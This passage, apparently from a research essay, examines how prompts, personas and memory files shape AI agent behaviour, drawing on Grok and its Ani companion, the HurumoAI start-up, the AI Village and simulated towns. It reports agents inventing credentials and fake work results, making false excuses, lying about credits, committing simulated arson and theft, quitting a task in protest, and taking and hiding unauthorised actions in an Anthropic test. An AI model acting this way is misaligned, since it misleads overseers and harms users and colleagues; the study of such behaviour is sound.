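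A few days later the name "MechaHitler" resurfaced for a different reason. Willison (2025) quoted xAI's explanation that Grok 4, its newest model, had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the internet and found the meme about itself. An agent that reads the web can adopt reports of its past misbehavior as part of its identity, even if no operator writes them into a persona. xAI adjusted the prompt again. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reported that the company kept the line about politically incorrect claims in Grok 4's public prompt, so xAI evidently didn't think that line had caused the problem.

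Outsiders could check part of such an account next time. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, asked a model the same open questions under two system prompts, converted the answers into numerical vectors and tested whether the two sets differed by more than chance. For Grok 4, they compared its public prompt with a version they had rewritten to favour a conservative Christian outlook. The test was right in all 50 comparisons, 37 with a changed prompt and 13 without. Someone who had been sampling @grok every few hours could have used this method to date the change in its behaviour, but not to identify which line caused it. The method can also detect harmless edits.

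The three lines probably contributed. The mechanism is plausible, the worst day coincided with the update, and Grok mirrored hostile users in other months too. They are much less likely to have been the whole cause. xAI could settle much of this by publishing its ablation results.

### Ani, a companion told to be jealous

Days after the scandal, xAI launched "Companions", animated characters that paying subscribers could talk to. The best known was Ani, a flirtatious anime girlfriend. Her instructions deal more directly with emotion than @grok's, because they specify a feeling and what to do about it.

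The text of those instructions comes from a leak, which Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion* traces to an X user who, on 14 July 2025, posted what they said was Ani's prompt. *xAI Ani System Prompt*, a blog post, reproduces a long version. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* later reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for several characters, including Ani. That report makes it credible that such a prompt existed, but it doesn't prove that every line of the circulating copy is genuine.

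The copy gives Ani a fairly harmless backstory. She is 22, comes from a "tiny, forgettable town" and grew up with a small dog named Dominus. But the emotion instructions put her in a codependent relationship with the user, from whom she expects "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". They also make her possessive and include the line, "You are EXTREMELY JEALOUS. If you feel jealous you shout expletives!!!"

@grok's tone line could escalate a conflict only if a post was already hostile, but Ani's jealousy can prompt a quarrel with a user who isn't hostile and has only mentioned dinner with a friend. Ani's prompt also contradicts itself about rudeness, telling her to be "cold and distant" with a rude user in one place and to shout expletives in another. The full prompt therefore isn't enough to predict whether an insult would cool the conversation or inflame it.

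The best published evidence on behaviour is Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026), a safety review by an American organisation that rates media for families. Its testers used Grok between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly posing as teenagers. As one would expect from Ani's instructions, they found companions that were possessive, compared themselves with the user's real friends and spoke with undue authority about the user's life. But the review includes no counts or breakdown by companion, and the testing took place months after the leak, so xAI could have rewritten the prompt by then.

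The app also encouraged users to stay by sending notifications that invited them back and by rewarding time spent talking with higher relationship levels and new outfits for the characters. If a companion complains about the user's friends, that design may be part of the reason, along with the word "jealous".

Users have reported possessive behaviour from other AI companions too. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites a Reddit thread in which users of Replika, an older companion app, described jealous and controlling behaviour. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one woman recalled a companion that told her not to wear a dress to a party and talked of suicide when she tried to leave. Another user had modelled that companion on a mentally ill character from a novel, so its persona may also have contributed. But jealousy is so common in fiction about lovers that a model might play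 any devoted girlfriend as jealous without being told to.

No published study appears to have measured how Ani's jealousy lines affected its responses. Controlled experiments have tested emotion instructions, but in economic games rather than relationships. A researcher could delete the jealousy and possessiveness lines, keep the girlfriend role, the town and the dog, and have a scripted user mention a friend or say goodnight. If Ani's responses included objections nearly as often as with the full prompt, the girlfriend role would account for most of them.

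## A start-up whose AI staff invented their own pasts

Rathbun had no backstory, and Ani's was in the prompt. In the summer of 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff set up a company, HurumoAI, whose agents invented their own backstories, including degrees, investors and weekend hikes. They also went off on very long tangents. Ratliff recorded the experience for his podcast, Shell Game.

*A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) lists the AI staff: Kyle, the chief executive; Megan, who ran sales and marketing; Ash, who ran technology and product; Jennifer, who handled human resources; and Tyler, a junior salesman. They could phone, email and message each other through Lindy, a platform for building "AI employees". A human intern, Julia, worked under Megan for a while. The company produced a working app, Sloth Surf, which sends an agent to waste time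 on the internet for the user and emails back a summary.

### What Ratliff wrote and what he left out

Ratliff put very little in the prompts. In Shell Game's *Minimum Viable Company* (2025), the first episode of the season, he summarizes Kyle's as "a serial entrepreneur who loves to rise and grind". He told Megan only that she had a technical background and was known for sales and marketing. In a later interview, Pioneers of AI's *Can an AI agent be your CEO?*, he remembered telling Kyle that it got up at 6 a.m. and checked the markets, but doubted he had used the words "rise and grind". The phrase became Kyle's catchphrase, so it matters a little whether Ratliff or Kyle came up with it. The episode is probably more reliable, since it is the earlier account.

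He spent much longer on the voices. For Kyle he chose a casual young American voice, partly because it sounded slightly stoned, which clashed with the early mornings. The voice can't have affected Kyle's behaviour directly, because the agents work only from text, but it may have affected how people treated Kyle.

Kyle had a little career history and some ambition, and neither founder had a grievance or any instruction about emotion. The agents invented the rest of their pasts when somebody asked. On an early call, ten minutes after creating Megan, Ratliff asked the agent to "remind me a little bit of your background". Megan described eight years in tech, first in product management at a mid-sized software company and then in marketing.

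His question assumed that Megan had a past, and answering "none" would have broken character. Ratliff said in UX Magazine's *The Confabulation Machine* that such a system will "make up absolutely anything to maintain the role that you've given it". Maty Bohacek, the Stanford student who built much of the company's software, similarly said in Shell Game's *Launch* (2026) that models readily invent stories to fit the persona they start with.

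The persona seems to have shaped what the agents made up, since a Stanford degree and a job in financial technology fit the stereotype of a start-up founder. But it can't be the only reason they made things up, because chatbots with no persona also invent answers when they don't have them.

### How an invention became a fact

At first the agents' inventions didn't last, because the phone software kept no record between calls. Ratliff and Megan agreed on the name Hurumo, which he had found in a fan dictionary as the Elvish word for "impostor". The next time he asked, Megan was having second thoughts about a different name, "DataSync". Ratliff tried pasting transcripts into a document by hand. Bohacek then built a system that recorded everything each agent did and said in that agent's own Google Doc, which the agent drew on in every conversation.

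This mostly cured the forgetting, but it also saved everything the agents had made up. In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), Ratliff described what happened with Kyle's education:

1. Kyle's prompt says nothing about a university.
2. Ratliff phones and asks Kyle to say more about itself. Kyle answers that it went to Stanford and worked at two earlier start-ups, one of them in financial technology.
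3. The system adds the call to Kyle's memory document. A model reading the document later has no way to tell this line from a true one.
4. Somebody asks about Kyle's background again. Kyle finds the line and repeats it.
5. The system saves that conversation too, so the document now mentions Stanford twice.

In the last step, repetition turns a mistake into a habit. Kyle's document eventually ran to about 300 pages, probably too much for the model to read at once, and even Bohacek had trouble making Kyle look at particular parts of it. An agent is much more likely to notice a claim that appears forty times in such a document than one that appears once. Ratliff told Pioneers of AI that the early-rising routine spread this way. Each mention added another copy to the document, until Kyle was bringing it up constantly.

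Over the same months, Kyle became pushier and interrupted people, while Megan didn't, even though both ran on the same model at least for a time. This suggests that their prompts and growing memories caused the difference.

While auditioning voices for Kyle, Ratliff also accidentally ran something like an ablation by erasing a large chunk of the agent's memory before each interview. In three of the clips in Shell Game's *This is Law* (2025), Kyle explains the company's name as a combination of two Japanese concepts, then as a Swahili word for coordinating, then as a Japanese concept of fluent coordination. With no saved answer, the model made up a new one each time. These are only a few clips picked for laughs, but they suggest that the persona prompted the model to invent an explanation and that the memory kept its story the same.

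A fake degree is fairly harmless, but fake work is worse because colleagues build on it. One agent phoned Ratliff to say that the company had done user testing and had 200 users, when it had done no testing. Ash reported that mobile performance was up 40% when nobody had done any development. According to Rock-Torcivia, such claims then became permanent facts in the agents' memories. If Megan looked up the call about user testing a week later, it could plan a campaign around the 200 users, and the plan would become a second document that seemed to confirm the first. Ratliff guessed in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up* that about 10% of what the agents told him was made up.

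Ratliff could edit the documents, so "permanent" is a bit strong. When Kyle claimed during an audition that the company had raised $1.2 million, Ratliff made a note to correct Kyle's memory. By the end of the season he was regularly removing falsehoods from hundreds of pages.

Outsiders could add false memories too. Ratliff found that if someone wrote to Kyle about a trip they had supposedly taken together, Kyle would "remember" the trip, add details, and keep a record of the friendship from then on. Presumably someone could plant an old quarrel the same way, though Ratliff mentions only friendships. The AI Village, where agents also keep notes over long periods, is a better place to look for remembered grievances.

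There is evidence from a controlled experiment that a false note can change what an agent does. In *Is this machine playing?*, researchers at MIT put thirteen agents on separate copies of a simulated island, each with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent was Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7. The first message it received was "Begin", and the software prompted it to continue whenever it stopped. Every hour for 30 hours the software reset the island and wiped the conversation, so the agent kept only its own files.

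One agent wrote down, wrongly, that the command for placing blocks couldn't stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. The researchers later deleted every mention of this belief and asked the edited agent and an intact copy to build the tallest tower they could, in five one-hour runs each. The edited agent built significantly taller towers. Both copies had the same model, persona and task, so the false belief must have caused the difference.

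The island agents sometimes caught their own mistakes. One had recorded that the rock couldn't be placed, then tried again from a greater height and found that it could. Another reviewed its record of 50 juggling catches, noticed that they had happened too fast to be real, and cancelled it. In both cases the agent could check its belief against the simulation. Kyle had nothing to check a Stanford degree against. Ash could have checked a user count, but after the launch Ratliff was still promising to connect Ash to the app's analytics.

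### The off-site and other tangents

In the best-known tangent, Ratliff joked about a company off-site and the agents started planning one, though they had no bodies and could not attend. Rock-Torcivia reports that they exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours and used up $30 of credits before Ratliff shut them down.

Telling the agents to stop may not have been enough. In a clip at the end of Shell Game's first episode, an agent mentions an order from "Admin" to drop the subject, then adds that its colleagues sound keen on the hiking. It seems to have weighed their enthusiasm against the order.

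The way Ratliff had connected the agents explains a lot of this. They did nothing until something triggered them, and a message from a colleague was a trigger, so each reply prompted another. Ratliff told Clearer Thinking that a question about the weekend could start such an exchange. One agent would say it had been hiking near San Francisco, another would say it loved that trail, and they could continue until the credits ran out.

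Another tangent began with a real event, an automatic security alert set off when Ratliff logged into Megan's email from his phone. Megan contacted Kyle, and on the phone they mistakenly concluded that the company had suffered a breach and had to shut down its systems and change every password. This was the closest the agents came to escalation. Nobody had told Megan to watch for alerts, and Ratliff was impressed at first. A human colleague would probably have asked whether anyone had just logged in.

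Limiting how much the agents could talk helped. Ratliff told them to weigh in on a conversation only once or twice, and Bohacek wrote a script that gave each agent a fixed number of turns in a meeting and ended the meeting if any agent went over. The agents kept their names, jobs and invented pasts, and by the last episode Ratliff said they rarely caused him nightmares any more. He had also learned which prompts sent them spiralling, so the limits may not explain all of the improvement, but it suggests that the lack of a stopping rule mattered more than the characters.

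The personas seem to have had more influence on what the agents digressed about, since an agent with no invented life has no weekend to discuss. The personas could also pull the agents back to work. When Ratliff told the staff to celebrate the launch of Sloth Surf, they organised a dance-off, but Tyler soon announced a switch "into sales mode" and proposed that everyone livestream the app.

The island researchers' rerun without a persona file tests more directly whether a persona makes agents wander. The file described a curious, easily bored character keen to explore, so this persona should make an agent wander if any does. The thirteen agents with the file built towers, climbed hills, went bowling with the rock and laid out constellations in cubes. The five without it also had a shorter system prompt. When a language model sorted the transcripts into a fixed list of activities, the two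 groups showed no clear difference in the range of things they did.

Opus 4.7, left alone and told to keep going, apparently finds plenty to do without being told it bores easily. The groups didn't differ, so the shorter system prompt matters little unless the two changes cancelled each other out.

The small size of the second group matters more, because individuals vary so much. One of the original thirteen drew figures on the ground in 25 sessions in a row and never climbed onto a platform. The paper acknowledges that the fixed list also limits how much variety the count can pick up. The count treats an agent that tries bowling once the same as one that bowls all day.

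The bigger problem for this question is that these agents had no task to leave. "Gets bored easily" might strongly affect an agent halfway through a stack of invoices but have no effect on one with 30 free hours. HurumoAI's agents did have jobs to neglect, but Ratliff had no second company, with agents without personas, to compare them with.

The MIT researchers have most of what they need for a better test. They gave agents one-hour goals, such as building as many five-block towers as possible, to compare experienced agents with new ones. They could get much closer to an answer by giving agents the same goals with and without the persona file and measuring how much of the hour each agent spent on something else.

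### What happened when Ratliff complained

Ratliff told Clearer Thinking that he had yelled at the agents more in six months than at any adult in years, mostly over work they had invented. They tended to apologize, and the apologies were often made up too.

When Megan forgot the company's name, it blamed a "total brain freeze moment". When Ratliff said it never seemed to remember their meetings, Megan called this a fair criticism, admitted to "dropping the ball", and said it had been spread too thin between HurumoAI and other projects. There were no other projects, and Megan couldn't remember the meetings because Ratliff hadn't yet given it a memory. An agent that described itself as software could have said it had no record of earlier calls, which would have told him what to fix. Megan instead made an excuse typical of an overworked colleague, which sounded reasonable enough to hide the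 fault.

Kyle also agreed to stop interrupting but kept doing it. On a three-way call, Ratliff repeatedly told it to stop, and each time it interrupted again to promise that it would. The problem was partly technical, because the agents received the call as text that didn't show who was speaking. Ratliff gave up on three-way calls, and Bohacek's limit on turns finally solved the problem.

Changing the prompt could work when complaining didn't. Kyle kept telling people it was a Lindy agent even after Bohacek wrote in its system prompt that it must not, but it stopped when he added the words "this is law".

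When challenged, an agent sometimes invented something new to defend its earlier claim. Kyle told the host of Pioneers of AI that it enjoyed hiking. When she pointed out that it had no legs, Kyle said it experienced hiking through other people's stories and pictures. When Ratliff proposed making Megan chief executive in Kyle's place, Megan said it wasn't sure it was ready and didn't want to go behind Kyle's back. In such conversations Megan often claimed to have another meeting and hung up, and other agents did the same when Ratliff told them they were doing badly. He suspected they had picked this up from their training data, since people do it too.

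None of the agents became hostile, as far as Ratliff's accounts show. He said he sometimes expected them to be angry with him and they weren't. In the sharpest line, from the clips at the end of the first episode, an agent tells someone that being partners "means both of us being fully present". Megan fired Julia by voicemail but then messaged her as though Julia still worked there, which looks more like confusion than malice.

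Kyle also faced real refusals. It pitched more than a hundred investors, and the few who replied mostly turned the company down. One asked where Kyle had found his email address so he could have it removed. Kyle told him, and the investor wished the company luck. Although Kyle was a pushy character with an ambition to defend, it took rejection better than Ratliff, who admitted to being frustrated on its behalf.

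A podcast is a selective record, but the selection probably strengthens the finding here. Ratliff had told Bohacek that he wanted the system to go "absolutely insane", so he had good reason to include any scene of a chief executive raging at investors.

Kyle's and Rathbun's personas both included high status or ambition, but only Rathbun attacked someone who turned it down. Rathbun's file also included an instruction not to stand down, and Kyle's prompt seems to have had nothing like that. This fits the idea that such an instruction matters more than ambition. But the agents also had different models and jobs, and an investor who declines a cold pitch gives an agent much less to argue with than a maintainer who rejects working code because an AI wrote it.

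## Agents with no assigned persona, and the same roles given to different models

Rathbun, Ani and Kyle all had assigned characters, so none of them shows what the same model would have done without one. The AI Village comes closer to showing this. AI Digest, a charity that tracks what AI systems can do, has run the Village on weekdays since April 2025. Models from several companies get their own computers and a shared group chat, and work on goals such as organising a park cleanup or selling merchandise. For more than a year, one of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, has blamed its computer for its own mistakes, and at one point it claimed that a hostile intelligence was attacking it.

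### What AI Digest puts in the prompt

In *How the AI Village works*, the Village's director, Binksmith, describes a prompt with three parts: basic information that staff wrote about the agent's situation and tools, the memory the agent wrote for itself, and recent events. Staff also include a reminder of the current goal. Binksmith mentions no personality traits, invented past or instructions about emotion. A few extra instructions go only to Gemini models, and the ones Binksmith quotes are about using the computer: looking up an item's position before clicking on it and never making two tool calls in one response.

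The evidence that Gemini had no assigned persona is good but incomplete. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, which gives researchers the agents' transcripts and memories, leaves out the exact prompts. Kozobarich writes in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the prompt tells each agent who it is. That may mean only its name, and the agents go by the names of their models. Even without an assigned persona, Gemini has its default Assistant character, which may be touchier than other models'.

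### Gemini's complaints

In July 2025 the agents competed to make the most profit from online merchandise stores. Gemini struggled to list a T-shirt for sale and published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI" on Telegraph, a site for posting articles. Carrigan's *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs* reproduces a long extract. Gemini wrote that it had fallen behind "not due to a lack of strategy or effort" but because of "a fundamentally broken environment". This counts as self-justification, since nobody had accused it of laziness. But Gemini spent most of the message asking for help, which is reasonable for a stuck agent.

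In *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, written after the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed a browser bug, an unresponsive button, an inaccessible folder and a broken terminal. AI Digest's editors added notes attributing most of this to Gemini's misclicks and mistakes in filling out forms, though they confirmed one real fault in the terminal software. They also noted that Gemini had emailed the help desk before publishing its plea and had ignored the reply. In the article, Gemini accepts the explanation of the misclicks that staff had given during the contest, but a few sentences later it blames "more bugs on other platforms".

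By February 2026, outside observers Kozobarich and Horwitz had watched the Village for many hours. Their *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* describes Gemini as an agent with a high opinion of itself. When the agents worked on reducing global poverty, Gemini appointed itself coordinator, told a colleague "Your goal is countermanded" and blamed problems on other models' abilities. Its displayed reasoning included remarks such as "elementary stuff really". The observers suspect that a smaller model had begun rewriting that reasoning in its own style, so the messages Gemini sent are better evidence. They also say that their account is far from rigorous, and as enthusiasts looking for drama, they were likely to find it.

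The closest thing to a refusal came during a chess tournament. On the last day, Gemini asked the help desk to fix "game-breaking bugs", and staff replied that it could do its best with workarounds. Gemini accused them of not taking its report seriously, called their behaviour "deeply disappointing" and quit. It then became a historian, documenting the perceived injustice. Gemini reacted this way even though no operator had given it a rank, a backstory or a grudge.

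However, it hardly escalated. Quitting a tournament does much less harm than publishing an attack on a named volunteer. Permissions may explain part of the difference from Rathbun, because AI Digest now requires agents to get staff approval before they contact strangers or post on websites meant for people, though they can still quarrel freely among themselves.

By June 2026 Gemini had begun blaming its problems on an adversary. It wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" which, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, claimed "irrefutable proof" of a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system". While the other agents played text adventure games, Gemini went off on a tangent and spent a week documenting attacks on its environment. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) counts 58 of them, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that summary, so the number may be wrong. Gemini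 then tried to install Hyphanet, a censorship-resistant network, to publish the manifesto there.

### How the memory file made things worse

Every 40 actions, the Village's software prompts an agent to write down what to keep and adds the entry to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent rewrites it to be shorter. The agent's next session starts from this file.

Tekofsky, in *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*, explains how this can entrench a mistake. Suppose Gemini clicks just beside a button, nothing happens, and it records a fault in the interface. After 37 such entries, Gemini takes its next misclick for another fault and records a 38th. If a staff member then explains that the interface is fine, the file will contain one correction and 38 reports of faults. When Gemini has to shorten the file, it will probably condense the 38 reports into a general rule and either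 keep the correction as an odd exception or drop it.

Kozobarich adds that condensing a memory keeps its conclusions but drops the doubts behind them, so "the button may be broken" can become "the button is broken". Kyle's invented degree came to be treated as fact in much the same way. But the degree came up only when somebody asked, while an expectation of faults affects how the agent interprets every failed click.

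Thirty-eight faults would suggest a badly built computer, and it is hard to trace how Gemini came to see an enemy behind them. It wrote of "systemic hostility" and "adaptive security barriers", perhaps because a single adversary would explain a long list of unrelated failures. Once Gemini had adopted that explanation, it treated even success as confirmation. When a web search for a tool to manage its firewall returned results, Gemini said that the search had "successfully bypassed the network blockade" and that the adversary must be filtering by keyword.

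The agents' distrust of staff had a slightly better basis. In 2025 they asked for help finding a shared file. When staff couldn't find it either, they assumed the agents had imagined it, and the agents concluded that staff were gaslighting them. Tekofsky, who helps run the Village, later admitted that the file existed and that another agent, OpenAI's o3, had forgotten to name it. Kozobarich describes what looks like the same incident but calls it a hallucination. If Tekofsky is right, the agents could remember at least one time when staff had wrongly blamed them.

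Memory can't be the whole explanation, because every agent in the Village keeps its own notes and most didn't invent a persecutor. Kozobarich and Horwitz saw the Claude agents start to treat the bugs as real too, but only after those agents had read Gemini's confident reports. The two researchers saw the same suspicion in a second Google model, Gemini 3 Pro. When staff told Gemini 3 Pro that the faults were its own errors, it requested a human volunteer to check. The volunteer couldn't reproduce the bugs, and Gemini 3 Pro then recorded in its memory that it had disproved them itself, leaving out the staff correction.

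This suggests a cause in the Gemini models, but that cause may only be inaccurate clicking. Gemini 2.5 Pro misclicks often, so it has more failures to write down than the other agents. Researchers could test whether it also tends to blame others by making a Claude agent's clicks miss equally often and seeing what it writes about them. They could also replace Gemini's memory file with another agent's, as researchers have done in memory-swapping experiments elsewhere. Nobody appears to have published either test for the Village.

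### What the 2026 intervention changed

On 22 June 2026 staff asked all the other agents to help Gemini, and let them take over its computer through a browser. Fifteen models joined the chat, and several urged Gemini to leave the firewall alone until it had run two ordinary checks, fetching a web page and simulating the installation of a program. Both checks succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 also pointed out that the blocked connections Gemini had found were normal firewall behaviour. Gemini then said it was "formally retracting" its theory of a hostile adversary.

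AI Village reports that the breakthrough took nine minutes, while the times in AI Digest's summary suggest the formal retraction came more than an hour after the staff message. A week later, the correction was still in Gemini's memory. Gemini had gone back to accepting the Village's goals but was no better at reaching them, and AI Village reported that "everything is now a bug".

By November the improvement had partly worn off. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile written by Claude Sonnet 5.5, says the retraction didn't last long and that Gemini still blames its tools before checking. Twice it misread a list and panicked that all its code repositories had vanished. It also reported that a website's search was "completely broken", then conceded that its testing was at fault.

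Gemini took criticism from colleagues fairly well. Claude Opus 4.8 spent months correcting Gemini's fiction and poetry, and Gemini thanked it. During a later project, GPT-6 Astra ordered Gemini several times to stop doing work outside its role. Each time Gemini apologised, promised "disciplined, silent inaction" and then overstepped again, which an operator might find tiring but which isn't hostile.

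The intervention seems to have removed the adversary for a while, but not the agent's habit of blaming the computer. That would make sense if the adversary was stored mainly in the memory file and the habit came mainly from the model. But this is only one agent, and AI Digest changed other parts of the Village over the same months.

The November memory file also shows that an agent with no assigned persona can develop one over a year and a half. In it, Gemini describes itself as a writer turned engineer and its recent past as "a story of transformation forged in public failure". This serves as a backstory, but the agent wrote it and the failures really happened. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* shows another agent's memory opening with a section headed "core identity".

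### The same ten roles in five towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) keeps the personas fixed and changes the model instead. It describes five simulated towns, each with ten agents, that ran for up to fifteen days. The map, rules, tools, starting resources and role descriptions were the same in every town. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini each ran all ten agents in one town, and the fifth town mixed the four models. Agents had to keep recharging their energy or die, and recharging cost credits, which they could earn, receive from others or steal.

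These agents had strong personas, each with a name, a list of traits, a role and an ambition instruction called a "north star". Some of the roles encouraged conflict. The description of Anchor, the conflict mediator, began, "You manufacture productive conflict." Flora, the resource strategist, had permission to "destabilize rivals". The prompt also required every agent to end its turn with a short phrase describing its emotional state.

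The prompt described violence and theft as criminal but listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence. The arson tool came with advice to use it only if "your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model could easily take that as a suggestion to play such a character.

The crime totals come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own write-up, and the other figures come from the paper. A crime here means a successful punch, theft or act of arson. The last column counts the times an agent begged for credits by claiming to have none when, according to the records, it had some.

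| Model running the town | Crimes | Crimes per 100 actions | Agents alive at the end | Proven lies about having no credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 5.3 | 10 | 3 |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | Varied by model | 3 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183, in about four days | 4.6 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 18 |

The counts are somewhat inconsistent. Akkil and colleagues give 237 violations for the mixed town instead of 352, and they count Flora's fires there as 28 in one place and 56 in another. But no plausible recount would close the gap between 0 and 683, and the gap can't be due to the personas, which were the same.

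A town with little crime can still be doing badly. The GPT-5-mini agents barely fought, but they failed to keep themselves supplied with energy and all died within a week. The Claude agents never hit or robbed anyone, but they told the most proven lies. The lie count somewhat overstates the difference, because one lie sent to five neighbours counts as five.

The role text still had an effect. Flora's described an economy in which "doing nothing is expensive". In the Claude town, Flora proposed an "Inaction Tax" on the first day, and the other agents voted for it. In the Grok town, Flora threatened Anchor on the first day, saying "Stagnant pitches cost us all—tax evaders pay first", and stole Anchor's credits five minutes later. Anchor called Flora a thief and demanded double the amount back. The persona seems to have given both Floras the same goal, while the model affected how they pursued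 it. Akkil and colleagues chose these episodes as illustrations, so the episodes don't show how often agents behave this way.

The experiment can't show how much the personas added to the violence, because every town had them. Gemini 3 Flash might have been peaceful with ten bland characters, in which case the 683 crimes resulted from both the model and the roles. Akkil and colleagues don't claim to rank the models either. They report one run per town, though they say repeated runs looked similar overall, and they used the companies' cheaper models.

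### The town with mixed models

In the mixed town, three agents ran on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. Two of the Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's count. The third, Anchor, had probably the most openly confrontational role of the ten but committed three. About 0.6% of Anchor's actions were violations, compared with 7.8% of Flora's. So neither the model nor an aggressive role was enough to predict what an agent would do.

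Grok agents' violations fell from 4.6% of actions in the Grok town to 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the restraining influence of calmer neighbours, but it may also reflect which roles Grok played. Grok had only three of the ten roles in the mixed town, and Gemini played Flora and Anchor, two of the three agents who fought in the Grok town's first 90 minutes. A fair test would rotate the models through the roles.

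Crime in the mixed town also levelled off after a steep rise. The paper raises the possibility that the agents had developed some restraint. Emergence AI gives a simpler explanation, which is that seven of the ten agents had died.

Kade, a risk researcher, ran on Claude in both towns. In the all-Claude town it took 1,826 actions without a violation. In the mixed town, Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On the tenth day Kade confronted Flora, listed the fires and added, "And I'm still here." Kade then stole from Flora twice, its only violations in 4,122 actions.

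Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning the agent's conduct shifted towards the norms of those around it. Akkil said in Shaastra's *how ai agents societies evolve* that one agent's crime tends to set off others, just as one hug leads to more hugs. That may be true of the towns in general, but Kade seems to have been provoked. It acted only against the agent that had burned down its home, and no agent in the all-Claude town had given it a similar reason. The other Claude agent, Lovely, lived among the same arsonists and committed no violations. Putting one scripted arsonist into the all-Claude town would show whether Kade would commit violations after losing its home even if its other neighbours behaved well.

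Kade's restraint also matters for judging Rathbun, which published its attack within hours of a closed pull request. Kade's persona told it to take risks that other agents avoid and to challenge them to high-stakes contests, and another agent had actually wronged it, but it responded with one threat and two thefts.

### An agent overruled by its colleagues

A Gemini model also stands out in a simulation that Anthropic published, this time for acting without permission. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave an agent in a fictional AI lab a written history in which colleagues had overruled its objections to an experiment. Over 20 runs per model, Gemini 3.1 Pro took unauthorised action in 19 and hid it in 11 of those, while Claude Opus 4.7 took unauthorised action in only 2. The other ten models fell between 3 and 13. Rates varied widely among models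 from the same company, with 13 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Lynch and colleagues warn against reading the rates as a ranking, because they were searching for failures and had refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. There is no known version of the scenario without the written history, so the rates don't show whether being overruled made any of these models more likely to act.

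## Refund disputes between agents with assigned personalities

*Emergence World* gave the same ten characters to different models but never changed the characters. Two studies from the University of Southern California vary both the models and their personalities. In these studies, language models argue over a refund with personalities the researchers drew at random. Because of the random draw, if disagreeable agents escalated more often, that would be much stronger evidence that the personality text was the cause than a single incident like Rathbun's could provide.

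### The jersey dispute

Both studies use the dispute from KODIS (KObe DISpute), a collection of role-played disputes. To build *KODIS*, Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,061 people from more than 75 countries and had them argue by text chat as buyer or seller, usually with another person and sometimes with GPT-4.

The buyer has paid $75 for a replica Kobe Bryant basketball jersey as a present for a terminally ill nephew, but a different player's jersey arrives. The seller replies that the listing never named a player and that all sales are final. The buyer believes the seller has since edited the website. According to the seller's instructions, however, the listing was clear and the buyer is probably trying to get a lower price. Each has posted a nasty review of the other, with the buyer calling the seller a "LIAR AND A CROOK" and the seller calling the buyer a "FRAUD".

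In the simulations, two agents have to settle five issues:

- whether the buyer gets a refund, which can be partial
- whether the seller withdraws its review
- whether the buyer withdraws its review
- whether the seller apologises
- whether the buyer apologises

Each agent has a private list of how much each issue matters to it, so a buyer who mainly wants an apology can give up the refund.

*Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025), which analyses the human disputes, explains that the instructions were meant to provoke an argument over facts, and they did. Hale and colleagues report that about 18% of the human disputes ended with someone walking away, compared with 3.5% in a similar collection where people negotiated a deal with no history of conflict. In the disputes that failed, sellers answered the buyer's anger with their own, and the buyer got angrier. In the ones that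 ended in agreement, sellers mostly didn't respond with anger.

Every agent in these experiments starts with a backstory and a grievance, even when its assigned personality is kind. Neither study removed the nephew or the insults for comparison, so neither can show what effect a backstory has.

### Fifteen adjectives

The personalities are based on the Big Five, psychology's standard set of broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Agreeable people tend to be warm and cooperative, and neurotic people are anxious and easily upset.

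For each of five traits, the researchers gave an agent one of six levels and picked three matching adjectives from a standard list, using "very" and "a bit" to set the strength. For kindness, the six levels would run "very unkind", "unkind", "a bit unkind", "a bit kind", "kind" and "very kind". The agent got all 15 adjectives, followed by the story of the jersey and the rules for negotiating. The researchers drew the levels to match the distribution of personalities among the human participants.

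This kind of persona is thin. An agent at the lowest level of agreeableness gets three hostile adjectives along with twelve others, which may well describe it as organised and imaginative. It has no instruction for what to do when someone refuses it something, whereas Rathbun had "Don't stand down".

*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) ran 250 disputes with each of four models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both agents in a dispute ran on the same model. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) ran 500 disputes with GPT-4o mini and 250 with each of the same Claude and Gemini models, then examined the traits one by one. Both studies compared the models with 248 of the human disputes.

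### Interests, rights and power

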